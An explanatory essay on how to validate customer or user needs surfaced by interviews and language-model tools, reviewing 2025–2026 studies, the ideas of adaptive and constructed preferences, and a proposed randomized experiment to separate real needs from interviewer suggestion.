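People who take part in a study as themselves, with no assigned goal, can raise needs that its designers never thought of. But researchers then have no list of right answers, unlike the designers of simulated-user benchmarks. If an interviewer reports that a shopper wants unsalted peanuts and no shop sells them, researchers need further evidence to show that the shopper would value them. The table lists four possible checks, from weakest to strongest.

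| Check | What it would look like for the peanuts | How a false need could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | A grocer thinks such a shopper would want them | The idea merely sounds sensible |
| Recognition | The shopper agrees that they want them | The shopper is being agreeable |
| Prediction | The shopper later picks plain crisps over salted ones | The shopper has another reason for the choice |
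| Costly choice | A shop stocks unsalted peanuts, and the shopper pays extra for them | The pack is a novelty, or the interview planted the idea |

The stronger checks cost more, since someone has to make the product before people can make a costly choice about it. Real needs can also fail the recognition check until a product that meets them exists. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that consumers in 2006 could not have said they wanted to swipe a phone screen because no product had shown them the possibility. The paper recommends watching how people work around the failings of existing products. A shopper who rinses the salt off peanuts gives evidence of a want without having to describe it.

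### What experts find plausible

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of LENS at the cybersecurity company eSentire. LENS uses a language model to extract the software features that staff ask for in interviews about their work. It then combines the transcripts with a description of the company's tools to infer features they did not ask for. One participant wanted information about analysts' performance collected in one place. LENS also proposed automatic notes for one-to-one meetings and automatic screening of recorded calls.

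LENS inferred 104 such needs from twelve interviews of about an hour each. Two of the company's experts rated them independently. One expected 73% to save time and the other 77%. They differed more on the size of the benefit, with one expecting large savings from 27% of the proposals and the other from 57%.

The experts did not rate proposals from any other source, so it is hard to tell how much the interviews contributed. A proposal to automate a tedious task may sound useful whether or not anyone wants it. Including proposals based only on the list of tools would have shown how many are rated useful just because they sound plausible. Sivakumar and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of perceived usefulness and the proposals as starting points for discussion.

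Even at its best setting, 27% of the explicit requests LENS reported were not requests. In about two-thirds of these errors, the interviewee had only mentioned doing something by hand, which the model was instructed not to count.

Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026) ran a better-controlled test of plausibility in *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*. Market research analysts turn customers' remarks into general statements of need. For example, when a customer complained that a new toothbrush lacked a 30-second timer, an analyst wrote that customers want to know how long to spend on each step of their routine. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna 13B, an older open model, on analysts' work from ten product categories, then applied it to wood stain, a category it had not seen.

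Three professional analysts judged statements paired with 150 sentences from online reviews, without knowing whether each statement was written by an analyst, the fine-tuned model or the untuned model. They accepted about 80% of the analyst-written statements as proper customer needs. The reported effect sizes imply rates of roughly 90% for the fine-tuned model and 24% for the untuned one.

The untuned model's statements followed from the reviews about as often as the analysts' statements, 91% of which did, so the model had not necessarily misunderstood the customers. It more often failed by writing something too vague or by naming a product feature instead of the benefit behind it. Where an analyst had written that customers want to see which areas they have already stained, the model wrote "Easy to see coverage".

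A model that has learned to write well-formed need statements can also produce them from text that has nothing to do with customers. Given the closing line of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the fine-tuned model returned "a better rest" as a customer need, although it correctly returned nothing for the novel's opening line. The blind ratings are good evidence that the model can do the analysts' writing task, but not that customers have the needs, because nobody asked customers about the statements.

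### What people recognise as their own

The next step is to ask the person, but agreeing is easy, and people's answers depend on how they are asked. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people immediately after 1,206 chats with six models. Another model scored their general comments at a lukewarm 1.97 on a scale from 1 to 3. When the interviewer asked the same people for a rating, they gave 4.58 out of 5. Some of this gap may come from the automatic scoring. Still, a developer who saw only the ratings would think that users wanted little more. In the interviews, they asked for images, more current information and more personal answers.

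In ordinary conversation, people often go along with a suggestion without saying whether they agree. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 cases in real chats where an assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users explicitly agreed in 7% of them. In another 41%, they continued in a way that moved the proposal forward, which could mean anything from approving of it to not noticing it.

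Even explicit approval can be weak evidence. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied qualities that people understand differently, such as originality. Their system, AttriFy, asks what a user means by such a quality and estimates how many interpretations remain possible. Once the description of the quality is specific enough, AttriFy writes a short program that scores each text in a collection. The user reads a description of the program and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes.

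In the study, 32 people spent 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that proposed programs after every answer. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how well the two systems helped them express what they meant. Sixteen people would choose the chatbot for a similar task and 12 would choose AttriFy, but 20 of these 28 picked whichever system they had used second. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether the extra questions helped.

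Participants accepted 88% of AttriFy's proposals and 91% of the chatbot's. When the researchers ran the accepted programs from both systems on 200 essays, 38% of the programs gave more than half the essays a score of zero. Most programs only searched for words on a fixed list. A zero can be correct if few essays have the quality, but a word list is a poor way to detect something like vulnerability. Participants may well have recognised the quality they cared about in the description without noticing that the program did not measure it.

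An interviewer can mistake agreement with a vaguely described need for evidence of a specific one. A shopper may sincerely agree that they want "healthier snacks" but have no interest in the unsalted peanuts a company develops in response. When interviewers check whether a person recognizes a need as their own, they should describe it specifically enough for the person to disagree. They should also include some needs the person probably doesn't have, to see whether they say yes to everything.

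### What predicts later choices

A claim about what someone wants is easier to test when it implies something about their later behaviour. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what a person wants. Their 267 participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. One version of the agent received only a person's first 13 choices, and the other only the written instructions. Participants could receive real money based on their own decisions or the agent's, so they had a reason to choose and write carefully.

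| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| An AI-written description based on those choices | 73% |

The instructions provided only about two-thirds of the improvement that the choices did. Two well-chosen earlier choices helped as much as the instructions. The AI-written descriptions did significantly better than the participants' own, so these preferences could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it.

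Participants also had trouble telling which version of the agent represented them better. When asked which should act for them, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate version, which is not significantly better than chance. This is a problem for the recognition check, since people may endorse an account of their preferences that predicts their behaviour less well than the alternative.

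Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found a similar gap. Fifty people made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have an AI help them write. Asked afterwards what mattered to them, they ranked urgency first on average. But the effort of writing the email predicted their choices, and urgency did not. A rule that weighted the features by people's stated priorities predicted their choices correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on their behaviour.

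These differences are small, and so is the gap in the stated rankings, where urgency averaged 2.06 and effort 2.18. The emails were also hypothetical. The change in people's explanations is more striking. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Interviewers looking for unmet needs should therefore ask soon after the experience, before people replace what happened with a tidier account.

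Even after these two studies, developers have reason to consider what people say as well as what they choose. Every lottery in the studies consisted of amounts of money and probabilities, so earlier choices covered the same features as later ones. When no earlier option had a feature, what the person says about it may be the best clue available. A prediction check on an unmet need has to use a related choice, such as whether someone who says they want unsalted peanuts avoids other salty food.

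The choice of test matters for the same reason in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026). Deng, Liu and colleagues interviewed homeowners about windows and doors in three ways, spending about $5,000 on each: an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, a fixed questionnaire answered aloud, and live interviews by professionals.

| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Human interviewer |
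|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Different needs found | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Needs found in 24 interviews | 111.5 | 75.9 | 109 |

The AI interviewer found as many needs per interview as the professionals did, and more for the same money. But a language model extracted the needs and software grouped them by similarity, and the list contains near-duplicates. Of the ten most common needs that all three methods found, four are different ways of saying that people want affordable replacements. The most common need that only the AI interviews found was a balance between quality and price, which a window company would already expect. The counts therefore overstate how many distinct needs the interviews uncovered, and longer conversations may produce more ways of phrasing the same need.

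Deng and colleagues then used the interviews to build digital twins, language models that stand in for particular people. The twins predicted how each person would rate advertisements that person had not discussed. Twins built from AI interviews and twins built from fixed questions were equally accurate, with predictions off by about one point on a five-point scale. Twins given only demographic facts did almost as well.

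The extra material from the AI interviews did not improve predictions, but this does not show that the extra needs were false. The advertisements were for existing products, and a wish for something the company doesn't sell may not affect how someone rates its advertisements. The twins predicted ratings better when a person's reasons for a rating had already come up in the interview. A fairer check would derive a specific prediction from each need and test it on a choice where that need should matter.

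### What people pay for

The strongest check is to build an option that meets the need, offer it alongside the existing ones, and see whether people give up something for it, such as money, time or another feature they like. Ellis and Huang's participants had money at stake, but no lottery offered them anything they had previously been unable to choose.

Timoshenko and colleagues describe several organisations that acted on newly identified needs, including the Product Development and Management Association, a professional body in the United States. Twenty interviews with current and potential members showed, among other things, that newcomers felt like outsiders because veterans knew one another and talked in acronyms. The association responded with new event formats and ways of integrating new members, and successfully introduced many of the changes at its main annual meeting. The researchers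 also mention a snowplough that can turn between narrow pavements, and cinemas with tiered seating.

These cases show that organisations can turn identified needs into products and services. They are much weaker evidence that the methods reliably find real needs. Nobody compared the changed events with unchanged ones. Companies also have little reason to publicise products that addressed a supposed need but failed to sell, so success stories like these could appear even if nine out of ten identified needs were false.

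A field test should keep the old options available and charge for the new one. It should also include a second new option, equally fresh and well made, that does not meet the need, because some people will try anything new. Tracking repeat purchases would also help, since novelty wears off. Low sales would be harder to interpret, because people may want unsalted peanuts but dislike this brand, or think them worth an extra 20p but not 50p. The test should therefore vary the price and ask people who declined why they did.

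### Wants that people have given up

All four checks can miss a need if people have stopped wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, and is unaware of the change. It does not choose the change in order to be happier, and it has learned nothing new about how the grapes taste.

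The economist Amartya Sen raised a related concern about measuring welfare by satisfaction or desire. People who have long been deprived may learn to expect little, and so report few complaints. Sen's examples include a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Hardly any of the widows did, although they were a particularly deprived group. Someone who took the answers at face value would have concluded that the widows needed less help.

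In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point to feminist and critical race scholars who make a similar argument about inequality. These scholars argue that power relations shape what people want in matters such as work, care and standing up for themselves, so people's current preferences are not simply free choices.

An adaptive preference is a worse problem for a learner than an ordinary missing option, because asking may not reveal it. A shopper who long ago decided that peanuts were not worth the bother will deny the need and choose accordingly, and may even walk past the unsalted pack when it finally appears. A check that finds no need therefore does not prove there is none, especially among people who have gone without for a long time. Sen's response was to look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well nourished, as well as what they say they want.

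### Wants that form during the asking

The main objection to interviewing people about unmet needs is that the questions may create the needs they seem to uncover. Kanwal and Tran review evidence from psychology and economics that people often form their preferences when asked instead of recalling a stored ranking. In one classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results as survival rates rather than death rates. People's apparent preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

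Choosing can itself change preferences, since people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Preferences about a need that someone has never had to put into words are likely to be like this, so the people an interviewer most wants to help may also be the easiest to influence.

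Remarks from Holter and colleagues' participants illustrate both possibilities. One said that AttriFy's question about what else mattered "made me carefully search within me" and brought out an authentic reflection. Another complained that the system kept returning to whether stories should leave loose ends, "which wasn't something I was interested in at all". That participant resisted, but someone with less firm views might have adopted the topic and later remembered it as their own.

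Further questions did not reliably narrow down what people meant either. From one answer to the next, AttriFy's estimate of how many interpretations remained open rose 46% of the time and fell 48%. A rise could mean that someone was discovering distinctions they cared about, or that the questions were leading them toward new interests. Holter and colleagues suggest tracking people's revisions together with their explanations to help tell newly expressed interests from changed ones. This would help, but people who have adopted a suggestion may explain it just as convincingly as a long-held wish.

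Even a costly choice does not fully answer the objection, because questions can affect what people buy. Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993) that asking people whether they intended to buy a car made them more likely to buy one. A purchase shows that someone wants the product now, but they may want it because an interviewer brought it up.

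The best reply is that a want can form during a conversation and still be genuine. The writer in the DiscoverLLM example knew what tone they wanted only after reading drafts that got it wrong. The drafts helped form the preference, yet the writer might hold it for years. What matters is whether a person *would* value something, even if they haven't thought of it yet. Kanwal and Tran accept that any system people interact with will influence what they want, and propose judging that influence partly by whether people endorse the result on reflection and whether the system avoids manipulating them.

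This reply works only if the person's response depends on the need. If an interviewer could produce equal enthusiasm for an invented need, the enthusiasm would be evidence only of the interview's influence. An experiment can measure whether people respond differently to real and invented needs.

### A test for suggestion

Suppose some users have told an interviewer they would like a chatbot to ask them a question before it answers, as one PRISM participant did. The researchers also invent a need, such as an estimated reading time above each answer. Independent raters must find the invented need about as appealing as the real one, and nobody can have raised it in an earlier round of open interviews.

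1. The researchers randomly assign 1,600 new users to four groups of 400. An interviewer asks everyone the same open questions about their recent chats.
2. In two groups, the interviewer also names a need and asks whether the user has it. One group hears about the reported need and the other about the invented one. In the remaining two groups, the interviewer names neither.
3. A month later, a new setting appears in each user's menu, with no mention of the interview. It meets the reported need for half of the users and the invented need for the other half. Users who heard a need named get the matching setting.
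4. Using the setting takes up part of the user's monthly message allowance, and the ordinary version remains available. The researchers record who turns the setting on and who keeps it on.

The results might look like this (the figures are made up):

| Share who keep the setting on | Need not named | Need named |
|---|---|---|
| Reported need | 20% | 32% |
| Invented need | 5% | 11% |

The left-hand column gives the clearest evidence. Among users who weren't told about either need, 20% paid for the setting that met the reported need and 5% paid for the one that met the invented need. Curiosity about new settings should affect both about equally, so the 15-point difference suggests that users had the reported need without an interviewer suggesting it. With 400 people per group, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

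The bottom row shows the effect of suggestion. Naming the invented need raised the share of people who paid for it from 5% to 11%. An interviewer who named needs and then counted buyers would have attributed all 11% to the need.

The larger increase for the reported need is weak evidence that naming it helped people discover it. Naming raised that need's share by 12 points and the invented need's share by only 6, but the comparison depends on how the increase is measured. Under the logit rule, naming added 0.63 to the value of the reported option and 0.85 to the value of the invented one, so on that scale suggestion alone could account for the whole increase. The 6-point gap between the two increases is also less than two standard errors with groups of 400, and the researchers would need about 1,300 people per group to make it three.

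A single invented need may be unusually dull or attractive, so the researchers should use several. Adding a group with no interview would reveal any influence from the open questions themselves. Checking again after a few months would show whether the named group's extra demand lasts. If it fades while the unnamed group's demand holds steady, it was probably a passing effect of the interview.

To look for adaptive preferences, the researchers could let some randomly chosen users try each setting for free for a month and then start charging. People often grow attached to what they have used, so willingness to pay might rise even for reading times. A much larger rise for the reported need would suggest that some people had to experience the option before they could value it. The researchers could not decide from the payments alone whether to give more weight to what those users wanted before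 the trial or after it.
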